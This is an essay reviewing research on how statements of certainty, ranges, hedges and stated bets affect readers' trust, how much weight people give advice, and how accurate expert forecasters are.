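In *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, Teigen and Juanchich found in nine studies with 2,784 people that authors who say they are certain often sound less confident as a result.

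In one study, about 300 people read short conversations. In one, Jack and Jill wake in the night and Jack asks the time. When Jill answered "It is three o'clock", 70% of readers thought she had checked. When she answered "I am certain it is three o'clock", only 28% thought so, and the rest thought she was guessing. Readers responded similarly when Dave told Dina the temperature of the sea. A third thought he had checked if he simply said it was 20 degrees, but only 7% did if he said he was sure.

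These readers had a point. Teigen and Juanchich asked a class of 25 students to play the part of Jill. With a watch to look at, 20 would give the plain answer, while 19 would say they were certain if they had no watch. People rarely say they are sure of something they have just looked up, so saying it suggests that they are relying only on their own judgement or that someone disagrees with them.

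Impersonal claims of certainty hurt a speaker's credibility less than personal ones. When one character told another how strong a local drink was, 54% of participants thought the speaker had read the label if he stated the figure plainly, 58% if he said "it is certain" and 21% if he said "I am certain". In another study, most people put more trust in a climate scientist who said it was "certain" that the sea would rise by 50 cm than in one who simply said that it would. When the scientist said "I am certain" instead, most people trusted the plain statement more.

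Plain statements can win readers' trust while hiding the author's doubts. The *Nature Human Behaviour* researchers stated their claims flatly in their titles but privately gave them a typical probability of 80%. Readers who respond like these participants may have thought the claims better founded than if the researchers had said they were certain. The casual phrase "I'd bet that breakfasts help", which Teigen and Juanchich did not test, might have the same drawback as "I am certain", because it also draws attention to the author's own judgement.

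### Four ways to admit doubt

Experiments on admitting doubt have seemingly conflicting results, partly because researchers have tested different kinds of admission. Suppose the breakfast author's best estimate is that breakfasts raise test scores by 2 points. The author could add a numeric range ("between 0 and 4"), add a verbal hedge ("though it could be somewhat more or less"), report that experts disagree about the effect, or write that we do not know how large it is.

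The best evidence comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which compares ranges with hedges and reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

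People who saw only the estimate rated their trust in it at an average of 4.52 on a seven-point scale. The average was 4.31 with the range, a difference that could be due to chance, and 3.51 with the sentence. The sentence also lowered trust in the report's writers from 4.55 to 4.19, while the range left it unchanged.

Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled all four experiments. They measured each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's ratings vary:

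| Compared with giving only the estimate | Numeric range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A fall of 0.55 would move a typical reader from the middle of the group that saw only the estimate to about its 29th percentile. The effects on trust in the source, which matter more for an author's perceived reliability, are much smaller. Readers seem able to doubt a number without trusting its source much less.

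Some of the lost trust in the number is reasonable. A reader who had never considered that unemployment figures might be wrong should trust them a little less after learning they are estimates. The range in the first experiment also allowed for an error of only about 5% either way, while someone told the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" might imagine a much larger error. Participants saw the number as more uncertain after reading the sentence, and further analysis suggested this was why they trusted it less.

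But people paid little attention to how wide a range was. In the second experiment, they found the number about equally uncertain whether the range was half or twice as wide as the original. In the third, a news-style article reported that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. The true fall could have been almost twice as large as reported or close to nothing, but people trusted the figure about as much as when it had no range. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that numbers make an admission of doubt look less like incompetence. If so, a range protects an author's reputation partly because it looks precise, even when it shows that the author knows very little.

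The way an author presents the range may matter. In the third experiment, trust in the number fell when the article gave only the two ends of the range or wrote "±99,000" after the estimate. It didn't fall significantly when the article gave the estimate with the full range in brackets, which conveys the same information as "±". In the fourth experiment, which used migration figures, "±" didn't significantly reduce trust either, so the difference may be due to chance. Marcus Davis's practice of giving both a best guess and a range for each animal seems safe either way.

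Short hedges had almost no effect. People who read "an estimated 116,000" did not think the figure any less certain than people who read "116,000". An author who conveys doubt with "about" or "estimated" will probably keep readers' trust, but only because readers haven't noticed the doubt.

Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test on the *BBC News* website in October 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of a real article, which gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure was slightly more uncertain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. This is good evidence that a narrow range doesn't reduce trust in ordinary news. The test didn't include the longer verbal statement,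 so it doesn't show whether that statement reduces trust.

### Doubt about forecasts

A stated bet is a forecast, but most of these figures described the present or the recent past. People might forgive doubt about the future more easily, since nobody can know it, or they might think a forecast is too uncertain to be worth reading. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) compared how people responded to uncertainty in both kinds of figure during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

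In their first study, which concerned the present, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Adding a range from 10% to 34% lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while adding a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower reduced trust by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the people who had produced the figure, but the statement lowered that trust by 0.12. The sample was large enough to detect even tiny effects.

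In the second study, 2,309 British adults read either that about 555 people a day had died in the past week or that about 591 a day were expected to die in the coming week. The range was 439 to 698 for the past week and 371 to 1,081 for the forecast. Neither range reduced trust in the number, but a sentence describing the uncertainty in words lowered it from 4.12 to 3.76, with about the same effect for the forecast as for the current figure. No version changed how much people trusted the source.

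In an experiment by Kreps and Kriner (2020), which Kerr and colleagues describe, people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number did. Kreps and Kriner concluded that ranges come "at a cost of eroding public confidence". The two studies' results may differ partly because they asked different questions. Kreps and Kriner measured trust in scientists in general, while Kerr and colleagues asked about the particular number and the people who had produced it. A person could think the modellers were honest and still decide that science had little to offer on the pandemic.

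Giving a range may sometimes increase trust. Dinerstein's *Reacting to Predictions* describes an experiment in which about 1,200 American adults read a forecast that global warming would raise the sea level by about 4 feet. Readers trusted the scientists slightly more when the forecast added that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. Adding only the upper figure made no difference. The extra trust disappeared when the message gave both figures and then said that nobody could know the full extent of the consequences.

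That last message combined a range with "we do not know", and readers seem to respond quite differently to the two. From a range, they can see how wrong the estimate might be, while "we do not know" leaves them to imagine it. Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment in which communicators lost trust by saying they were "not exactly sure" how effective a flu vaccine would be. But in a study of British economic growth figures, a warning that the estimate would probably be revised did not affect trust in the source. Perhaps readers saw revisions as a routine part of a statistician's work. The breakfast author could try something similar by writing that the evidence doesn't settle the question yet but results from a large trial are due in two years.

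The evidence on expert disagreement is thinner. Teigen and Juanchich cite earlier research for the view that disagreement is an especially damaging source of doubt about science. Their own results fit this view, since people thought climate scientists agreed more about a prediction when nobody mentioned certainty. Disagreement gives readers a reason to doubt every expert involved, because at least one must be wrong and readers can't tell which. Jefferson's public argument with Cochrane's editor-in-chief over masks may have done more harm than the word "inconclusive" did, though nobody measured the effect.

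### How readers might respond to each ending

"The evidence is inconclusive" is closest to "we do not know", because it gives no estimate and puts no bounds on the uncertainty. If the article adds that some studies found a gain and others found nothing, readers may also think that experts disagree. The evidence so far suggests that these ways of admitting doubt are more likely than others to reduce readers' trust.

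The comparison isn't exact, because "inconclusive" describes the studies, whereas most of these experiments added doubt to a particular number. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct uncertainty, which is doubt about the claim itself, from indirect uncertainty, which is doubt about the quality of the evidence behind it. In a criminal trial, doubt about the defendant's guilt is direct, while doubt about a forensic expert's competence is indirect. Readers could respond differently to the two. The balanced texts about vaccines and nuclear power stated the quality of the evidence and lost no trust, but they also changed several other things.

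"Inconclusive" also gives readers no figure to distrust. In the experiments, the verbal statement reduced trust in the number beside it much more than trust in the source. If the same holds for a whole article, an author who writes "inconclusive" should seem only slightly less reliable. The larger effect may be that the article influences readers' beliefs less, as happened with the unconfident advisers.

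A stated 70% also differs from the ranges in these experiments because it gives the chance of an event, while the ranges showed how far off a measurement might be. An author can use it to express doubt about the outcome without looking unsure. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain doesn't know whether it will rain, but may be quite confident that 70% is the right number. A forecaster who says "I'm really not sure, maybe 70%" gives the same probability but makes a much weaker impression.

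In Sah and colleagues' study, an adviser who was "30% confident" in a ten-pound range was both giving a low probability and sounding unsure of the answer. People may have disliked the low number, the apparent lack of expertise, or both. An author can address the apparent lack of expertise by stating a 70% estimate plainly and explaining what it is based on.

None of these experiments gave people the same article with different endings, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of ending with a bet. They give some reason to expect that "70%" would win slightly more trust than "inconclusive" before the trial's results are out, because it is a number and indicates which outcome is more likely. The effect of the $200 offer is harder to predict. Readers might see it as a commitment or as a sign that the author was guessing, and some might object to the gambling, as Margaret Sullivan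 did.

Researchers could run a simple, direct test by giving three groups of readers the breakfast article, each with a different ending: "inconclusive", "70%" or the $200 offer. They would ask readers how reliable the author seemed and how likely they thought the trial was to find a gain. They could then tell half of each group that the trial had found a gain and the other half that it hadn't, and ask again about the author. If two endings differed in their effect on trust by 0.21 standard deviations, as the verbal statement and the plain estimate did for trust in the source, about 360 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many readers.

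## Whether readers over-trust researchers' predictions

The evidence is mixed on whether readers over-trust researchers' predictions, which is the premise of the argument for leaving out a number. In one study, Americans expected psychologists to predict the social effects of the pandemic better than most other groups could, although psychologists had done no better than the public. But in experiments where people can revise an estimate after seeing someone else's, they usually revise it too little. How much they revise it depends on how good they think the adviser is, so the same reader can over-trust one author and under-trust another.

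### Measuring over-trust

Suppose a reader and an author each estimate what percentage of a region's schools will offer free breakfasts next year. The reader's final estimate mixes the two:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × reader's estimate + *w* × author's estimate.

Sah and colleagues measured influence by a weight, *w*, which is 0 if the reader ignores the author and 1 if the reader adopts the author's figure.

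How much weight the author deserves depends on how accurate each of them is. Their error variance is the average squared size of their errors, assuming that neither tends to guess too high or too low. An error variance of 400 means that they typically miss by about 20 percentage points. If the reader's error variance is *R*, the author's is *A* and their errors are independent, the final estimate has an error variance of

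(1 − *w*)²*R* + *w*²*A*.

This is smallest when *w* = *R* / (*R* + *A*). A reader who gives the author more weight than that over-trusts the author.

If the reader's and the author's estimates both have an error variance of 400, the best weight for the author's estimate is 0.5, which leaves an error variance of 200. An over-trusting reader who gives it a weight of 0.8 is left with 0.04 × 400 + 0.64 × 400 = 272. That is worse than 200, but much better than the 400 they would have had without seeing the author's estimate.

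The reader's opinion of the author is less sound. A weight of 0.8 would be right if the author's error variance were 100, so this reader is acting as if the author typically missed by 10 points instead of 20. They would also expect their own final estimate to have an error variance of 80, when it is 272, so they might bet too much on it or stop looking for evidence too soon.

### When over-trust does harm

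Comparing the formula with *R* shows that the reader ends up less accurate than before only if *w* is more than twice the best weight. This is why the readers in the earlier example, who moved from 50% to an author's 70%, broke even if the evidence justified 60%, since they had moved exactly twice as far as they should have. If the author is at least as accurate as the reader, the best weight is at least 0.5, so even a reader who adopts the author's figure outright will not lose accuracy.

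Readers can become less accurate by relying too much on an author who is less accurate than they are. If the author's error variance is 1,600 and the reader's is 400, the best weight on the author's prediction is 0.2, and any weight above 0.4 makes the reader worse off. At a weight of 0.8, the reader's error variance rises to 1,040.

A biased author can do harm even when their estimates vary no more than the reader's. Suppose the author campaigns for school breakfasts and overestimates by 20 points on average. This raises the author's average squared error by 400, to 800. The best weight for the author's estimate falls to one third, and a reader who gives it a weight of 0.8 ends up with an average squared error of 528.

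If the reader and the author both relied on the same misleading news story, they will tend to miss in the same direction, and averaging their predictions will cancel less of the error. This only reduces the benefit of listening to the author when the two are equally accurate, but when the author is somewhat less accurate, it can make an otherwise harmless weight on the author's prediction harmful. For example, if the reader's error variance is 400 and the author's is 600, giving the author's prediction a weight of 0.8 leaves the reader's error variance at 400 if their errors are independent, but raises it to 478 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A reader who doesn't know about the common source may also take the author's agreement as confirmation and become too confident.

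### Psychologists' predictions in the pandemic

*On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments* (Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that the public overrates researchers' predictions. The team first collected 719 statements about the pandemic's effects that 213 academic psychologists made in newspapers and magazines between mid-March and mid-May 2020. Just over a quarter of the statements were forecasts, and about as many fell outside the speaker's area of expertise. Nearly half came with no justification. When psychologists did give one, they usually pointed to current events, such as people hoarding toilet paper, and cited research only 21% of the time. They cited research no more often in opinion pieces they wrote themselves, so journalists had not simply cut the references to it.

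To find out how accurate such judgments were, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 717 scientists in April and early May 2020 to predict how American society would change. About 80% were psychologists, and most of the rest worked in other behavioural sciences. A sample of 394 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, answered the same questions. The researchers then checked national surveys and other records to see whether each measure had gone up or down. They had data on ten topics after six months and on five after a year. The share of scientists who got the direction right varied enormously:

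| Topic | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 9% |
| Charitable giving | 59% | 38% |
| Violent crime | 54% | 65% |
| Loneliness | 17% | 21% |
| Average of all topics with data | 50.5% | 35.1% |

Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The scientists did no better than the public, and the statistical comparison favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by a factor of 95. Scientists who reported expertise in a topic were no more accurate on it than the others. Hindsight barely helped. Another 270 scientists, who judged in the autumn what had happened over the previous six months, were right 51.9% of the time. But the scientists were less confident than the public.

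In March 2021, the researchers asked 203 other Americans how accurately ten groups could predict changes of this kind. The respondents put psychologists near the top, level with public health scientists and above economists, political scientists and doctors. They put the average American near the bottom, just above politicians. They also preferred psychologists' policy recommendations to those of most other groups.

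These people clearly overrated psychologists relative to themselves. That isn't quite the same as over-trust, because nobody measured how far they would move towards a psychologist's prediction. If the two groups had been equally accurate and made independent errors, people would have done best to give a psychologist's prediction the same weight as their own (0.5). But scientists and the public made strikingly similar predictions, and both tended to be too gloomy, so their errors were far from independent. For example, most psychologists expected Americans to become less satisfied with their lives, and only 13% of the scientists got that question right. Someone who already expected the same decline would have gained only false confidence from a psychologist who agreed.

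The study covers few topics in one very unusual year, and some of them, such as loneliness and depression, are closely related. The scientists were also volunteers answering a short survey. Hutcherson and colleagues discarded answers from anyone who took under five minutes, and they think most of the rest relied on intuition, much as psychologists do when journalists ask them for comment. The results are therefore a good reason to distrust a researcher's quick comment on a broad social trend, but they provide less evidence about an author who has read a dozen studies of one programme.

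### The seer-sucker theory

The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong had made a similar complaint about experts in general four decades earlier. *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980) proposed that however much evidence there is that nobody can see the future, "suckers will pay for the existence of seers". He limited the theory to forecasts of change, and thought experts could be very useful for assessing a current situation. He also thought that a little expertise helped with forecasting, but that anyone could acquire it quickly and more of it added almost nothing, so he advised clients to hire the cheapest expert.

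Much of Armstrong's evidence came from finance and psychology. Alfred Cowles had checked 90 forecasts of changes in the stock market by William Hamilton, a *Wall Street Journal* editor with a reputation for foresight, and found that half were right. In another study, undergraduates, trainees and psychologists with doctorates listened to short interviews with three clients and predicted how each client would answer personality tests. The trainees did as well as the psychologists, and both did better than the undergraduates. When 12 hospital staff predicted how long 379 mental patients would stay, those with more experience in psychology were no more accurate. Armstrong found three studies in which experts did better, but the advantage was small in each.

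The evidence so far is about how well experts predict, but Armstrong also argued that people trust experts who predict poorly. His best example was a 1978 study of New York courts, which relied on psychiatrists to judge whether mental patients were dangerous. Numerous studies had shown that psychiatrists could not predict this, yet 87% of the courts accepted their opinion. Armstrong suspected that clients often want protection from blame more than they want accuracy. A judge who follows a psychiatrist's opinion can blame the psychiatrist if a released patient hurts someone.

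If he was right about the motive, paying for a forecast or deferring to it doesn't show that the client believes it. In another of his examples, six Michigan hospitals paid for expert forecasts of how many beds they would need, but the administrators kept to their own plans where the experts disagreed with them. They would have done better to trust the experts more, because they ended up with 50% more beds than they needed.

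Armstrong admitted that nobody knew when his theory held and that it might not apply to every kind of forecasting. His short article reviews studies he found persuasive and includes very little about how much weight clients gave to the forecasts they heard.

### How much weight people give advice

Psychologists have measured many times how much weight people give to advice. In a typical experiment, people make an estimate, see an adviser's estimate and then give a final answer. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people discounted advice in favour of their own opinions. It also found that people formed views of an adviser quickly, and that advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than they could gain one.

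Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date 15 historical events. The students then saw another student's guess at each date and could revise their own, with a small bonus for accuracy. In one sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal, the initial answer was 1905 and the adviser's answer was 1830. On average, the students gave advice a weight of 0.27, which here would mean a final answer of 1885. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.5 would have produced an answer within two years of the correct date.

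Yaniv calculated that the best weight to give the advice averaged 0.44 across all the questions. The advisers were about as accurate as the students, so the students had no good reason to favour their own estimates so heavily. Even so, their average error fell from 56 years to 45. Most of the benefit came from giving the advice any weight at all, since increasing every weight by 0.17 to make up the shortfall would have reduced their errors by only another 3% to 6%.

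The students who knew more history gave advice less weight (0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others). In a second experiment, knowledgeable students also gave less weight to advice further from their own answer (0.17 for distant advice, compared with 0.33 for nearby advice). An author with a surprising prediction may therefore have most trouble persuading the readers who know the subject best. Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the adviser's. If so, readers should discount a stated bet less when the author explains it, though these students saw only numbers.

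*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) found the same tendency in a milder form in later experiments. It combined 129 data sets from 17,296 people, who gave advice an average weight of 39%. The true average may be lower, because studies with low weights may have gone unpublished and researchers usually count people who move away from advice as having merely ignored it.

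People gave advice a weight of 32% when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, likewise found that people discounted an expert's advice less than a novice's. They also found that people discounted advice less on hard tasks than on easy ones.

Bailey and colleagues treat 50% as the rational weight, but that is right only when the adviser and the recipient are equally accurate and make independent errors. For a reader with an error variance of 400, the weight of 48% that people give a promising adviser can be much too low or much too high:

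| Author's error variance | Best weight | Reader's error variance at the best weight | At a weight of 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 131 |
| 400 | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 1,600 | 20% | 320 | 477 |

In the last row, the author sounds like an expert but is much less accurate than the reader. This is the only row where the reader would do better by ignoring the author.

### How both findings can be true

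People can overrate an author and still give the author's estimate too little weight, because they overrate themselves even more. Suppose the reader and the author both have an error variance of 400, but the reader thinks the author's is 150 and their own is 100. The reader will give the author's estimate a weight of 100 / (100 + 150) = 0.4, when the best weight is 0.5. Researchers who asked this reader how accurate the author was would find that the reader overestimated the author, as Hutcherson and colleagues found with psychologists, while researchers who measured the reader's final estimate would find the discounting that Yaniv found.

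Telling people how accurate an adviser is doesn't entirely stop them from giving the advice too little weight. In Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, 89 people judged which way dots were moving on a screen and received advice from seven artificial advisers. They relied more on some advisers than others, as they should have, but still gave their own judgment too much weight, even in an experiment where they were told in advance how accurate they and the adviser were. Their use of advice was furthest from optimal when the adviser was good. Nobody had a reputation to protect in this task, so people may behave differently with a human expert.

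Readers can also over-trust advice when they know little about the adviser. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, people who couldn't check a confident adviser's accuracy followed the advice almost completely, though they believed that the adviser had seen a better photograph. Bailey and colleagues found that when people knew nothing about an adviser's quality, they gave the advice a weight of 35% on questions with a definite answer and 55% on uncertain or subjective ones. The uncertain or subjective questions include share-price forecasts, which resemble stated bets, but also ratings of services, which can't be proved wrong.

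Reading an article also differs from taking part in these experiments. Participants have to give an estimate before they see the advice, which may make them reluctant to change it. Few people write down the chance that school breakfasts raise test scores before they read about it. A reader with no opinion has nothing to average with the author's 70%, and may adopt it. That needn't be a mistake if the reader's own guess would have been very poor, but the reader could still improve on the author's number by asking how often similar programmes succeed. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* adds that most of these studies don't involve advice in the ordinary sense of an opinion given to help someone. People might be more trusting of an author who is trying to inform them, or more suspicious of one trying to persuade them.

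### Responses to forecasts about AI

In recent experiments on how the public responds to predictions about AI, most people changed their views very little. Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, surveyed full-time workers in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. The workers estimated what percentage of jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. They then read that a well-known study put the share it could replace at either 14% or 47%, chosen at random, and estimated again. The analysis covered 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese.

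On average, Americans moved their one-year estimates 2% of the way toward the study's figure and their ten-year estimates 7% of the way. The Japanese moved theirs 3% and 11% of the way. Seeing 47% instead of 14% therefore raised the average ten-year estimate by only about two points in the United States and four in Japan. Nearly half of the Americans and 59% of the Japanese did not change their ten-year estimate. Americans who were confident in their first answer moved their ten-year estimates about 5% of the way toward the study's figure, while the rest moved theirs about 15%.

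The workers gave the prediction so little weight partly because they knew little about the study. The survey left out the study's name and the timing of the job losses, and a person can believe that AI could eventually replace 47% of jobs without expecting it to replace many next year. The workers also earned no bonus for accuracy, unlike Yaniv's students. Their caution may even have been wise. The original research had estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, and Aoki and colleagues changed this to "replaced" to make it easier to understand. Anyone who adopted the 47% would have been trusting a forecast that the original researchers hadn't made.

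Dates didn't have much effect either. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang describe an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Some read a forecast that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. People who read any of the forecasts worried more about technological unemployment than the control group. An earlier date generally didn't make them more worried about losing jobs, and it didn't make them more willing to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. A person could believe the forecast and still not change their mind about policy, so these answers don't directly measure how much weight people gave it. But according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts also had little effect on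 when people expected the losses to happen.

A reader of the breakfast article who started at 50% and gave the author's "70%" a weight of about 10%, as the American and Japanese workers did with advice, would move only to 52%. With a weight of 55%, which people give on uncertain questions to advisers they know nothing about, the reader would move to 61%. Schukraft fears that readers will copy an author's number into a spreadsheet, which would mean a weight of 100%. That may be realistic for analysts who need a figure and have none of their own, but none of these experiments studied such analysts.

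Advocates of withholding numbers also tend to overlook the errors caused by trusting too little. In the example where the reader and the author are equally accurate, a reader who gives the author's prediction a weight of 0.1 has an error variance of 328, compared with 272 for the over-trusting reader, who gives it a weight of 0.8.

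## Whether studying a question improves forecasts on it

Readers should give an author's 70% more weight the more the author learned about the outcome by studying the question. People who know a subject usually predict better than people who know nothing about it. But specialists with years of experience predict little better than informed outsiders, and a simple statistical rule often does as well as either. The argument for writing "inconclusive", which depends on the author having learned very little, is therefore partly right.

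Most researchers have measured expertise, which isn't quite the same as study, by comparing professors with students or the public. The breakfast author wants to know whether reading a dozen trials improved one particular forecast. A few experiments come closer to testing this by giving people more evidence on a question and checking whether their predictions improved.

### Three comparisons

Someone who claims that experts can or can't predict may be comparing them with the general public, informed outsiders, a simple rule, or a skilled forecaster. The same expert can look good against one of these and poor against another.

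Suppose the breakfast author forecasts the results of many education trials, 65% of which find a gain. From reading the earlier studies, the author can correctly sort the trials into a half with a 75% chance of finding a gain and a half with a 55% chance. An economist from another field, who has read only a good summary, sorts them the same way but says 70% and 60%. A rule gives every trial 65%. A member of the public thinks most new ideas fail and gives every trial 40%. Their expected Brier scores are:

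| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 75% and 55% | 0.218 |
| Informed outsider | 70% and 60% | 0.220 |
| Simple rule | 65% | 0.228 |
| Member of the public | 40% | 0.290 |

The author forecasts much more accurately than the member of the public, but only slightly more accurately than the outsider or the rule. The author's number can therefore help a head teacher who would otherwise guess a great deal, but it adds very little for a ministry analyst who already knows how often such trials succeed.

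### Tetlock's study of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made all three comparisons in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the best-known study of expert prediction. Over about two decades he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He asked them about topics and parts of the world both inside and outside their specialities. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's (2007) *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*.

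A typical question had three possible answers. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives the example of an expert dividing ten points between economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. He compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which would give each answer a one-in-three chance.

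The experts, who typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience, barely beat the chimpanzee. Overconfidence can produce this result even when experts know something useful. Suppose each question has three possible answers and an expert's favourite is right half the time. If the expert gives the favourite 50% and the others 25% each, the average Brier score is 0.21, slightly better than the 0.22 the chimpanzee gets by giving all three answers equal probability. If the expert instead gives the favourite 80% and the others 10% each, the score is 0.25, which is worse than the chimpanzee's.

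Members of the public did far worse. Tetlock's only major test of them used psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, who were less accurate than both the experts and random guessing. But informed outsiders did about as well as specialists, and experts were no more accurate on questions in their own field than on others. In Edge (2015), Tetlock recalled that a lunch companion predicted in the late 1980s that the average political expert would struggle to forecast better than an attentive reader of the *New York Times*.

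A simple rule that predicted more of the same slightly beat the average expert, and formal statistical models beat everyone. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock describe "diminishing marginal predictive returns of knowledge". They think that in politics and economics, someone who reads a good newspaper attentively already has most of the predictive benefit of knowledge, and that a doctorate or professorship adds almost nothing.

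How experts thought made more difference to their accuracy than their qualifications did. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for experts who explained everything with one big idea, and "foxes" for those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them. Foxes predicted better, and when a result surprised them, they changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount the rules of probability required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

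But even foxes could think too much about a question. Tetlock asked some experts to break the possible futures of Canada, which then faced a referendum on Quebec's independence, into many detailed scenarios and to give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 158%, and 209% for foxes. Each scenario seemed plausible once the experts had pictured it. After they scaled their numbers back to 100%, the foxes' forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'. An author who spends months imagining how a school breakfast programme might succeed or fail could overestimate the probability of each outcome in the same way.

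### What the critics say

Bryan Caplan, who advocates betting, admires Tetlock's book but thinks it makes experts look worse than they are. He argued in Econlib (2005) that Tetlock left out questions experts would consider "dumb", the ones they agree on and usually get right. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he adds that the questions were also too easy for the "chimpanzee", which stands for random guessing. Tetlock had already divided the answers into sensible ranges, so random guessing could not produce absurd forecasts such as growth of a million per cent.

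The choice of questions can greatly affect experts' scores. Suppose experts are justifiably 95% sure of the answers to 60 of the 100 questions in a field and have no idea about the other 40. Their expected Brier score is 0.13 on all 100 questions, but 0.25 on the 40 hard ones, the same as anyone gets by always saying 50%. When Caplan first suggested that the choice of questions explained Tetlock's results, Robin Hanson replied that it was a fine hypothesis and that he hoped someone would test it.

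Caplan's defence doesn't help the breakfast author much, because a stated bet by definition concerns an unsettled question and so belongs with the 40. Caplan agrees that experts make overconfident predictions on controversial questions and should stop.

Collins suggests another excuse, that the experts had nothing at stake in the survey and probably answered many questions without much thought. He then wonders why they did no better in their own fields, where they might have had a suitable model. The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2010) finds the result unsurprising because he thinks that people become experts by accumulating facts, and that their training doesn't give them a reliable way to turn those facts into predictions.

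Tschoegl and Armstrong accept that experts forecast badly but think that even hedgehogs are useful to readers who consult several people. Tschoegl spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a bank in Tokyo, and found that his clients wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He suggests that their approach was roughly to consult four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic one, then average the six forecasts and see how far apart they were. Readers like these can find a bold author useful even if the author isn't right very often.

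In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock calls it dangerous to ignore experts completely. But his results do mean that an author's credentials are a poor guide to whether a political forecast will beat a well-read person's guess.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The breakfast author is forecasting a trial, which differs from forecasting an election or a war. Researchers seem to be better at forecasting trials, though specialising still adds little accuracy.

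DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes under different incentives, such as a small payment per 100 points, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. They showed 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, the results for three of the incentives and asked them to predict the average score under 15 others.

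The average of all 208 forecasts missed by 93 points, about 5% of a typical score. Individual academics missed by 169 points on average, and 96% of them did worse than the group's average forecast. Averaging the forecasts of five academics cut the error to 114 points. A reader who finds five authors' stated bets on the same question would therefore do well to average them before trying to identify the best author.

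Full professors were slightly less accurate than assistant professors. The academics with the fewest citations were the most accurate, although the group had expected its most cited members to do best. Those who had published on a particular kind of incentive predicted its effect no better than the others did, and the data rule out an improvement of 9 points or more.

Undergraduates, business students and online workers made larger errors than the academics, mainly because many of them guessed too low for every incentive. But they ranked the incentives from least to most effective just as well. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the online workers' forecasts, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.83 for the academics. This evidence suggests that a head teacher choosing between breakfasts and tutoring might learn as much from a large group of non-specialists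 as from specialists, but would need the specialists more to estimate how many points breakfasts would add.

The academics averaged about 21 minutes on a task that few had thought about before. DellaVigna and Pope warn that experts might have a larger advantage on subjects with more existing research, or when they take longer. So although their experiment is a good test of general expertise, it is weak evidence on whether careful study improves forecasts.

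A German experiment on education policy found a larger gap between experts and the public. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economics professors and a representative sample of adults to predict what share of Germans in a survey would support higher spending on schools. In the survey, 77% supported it. The professors had predicted 65% on average, and the public 47%. The professors also did better at predicting how support would change when people learned how much the country already spends. But specialists in the economics of education had little advantage over other economists.

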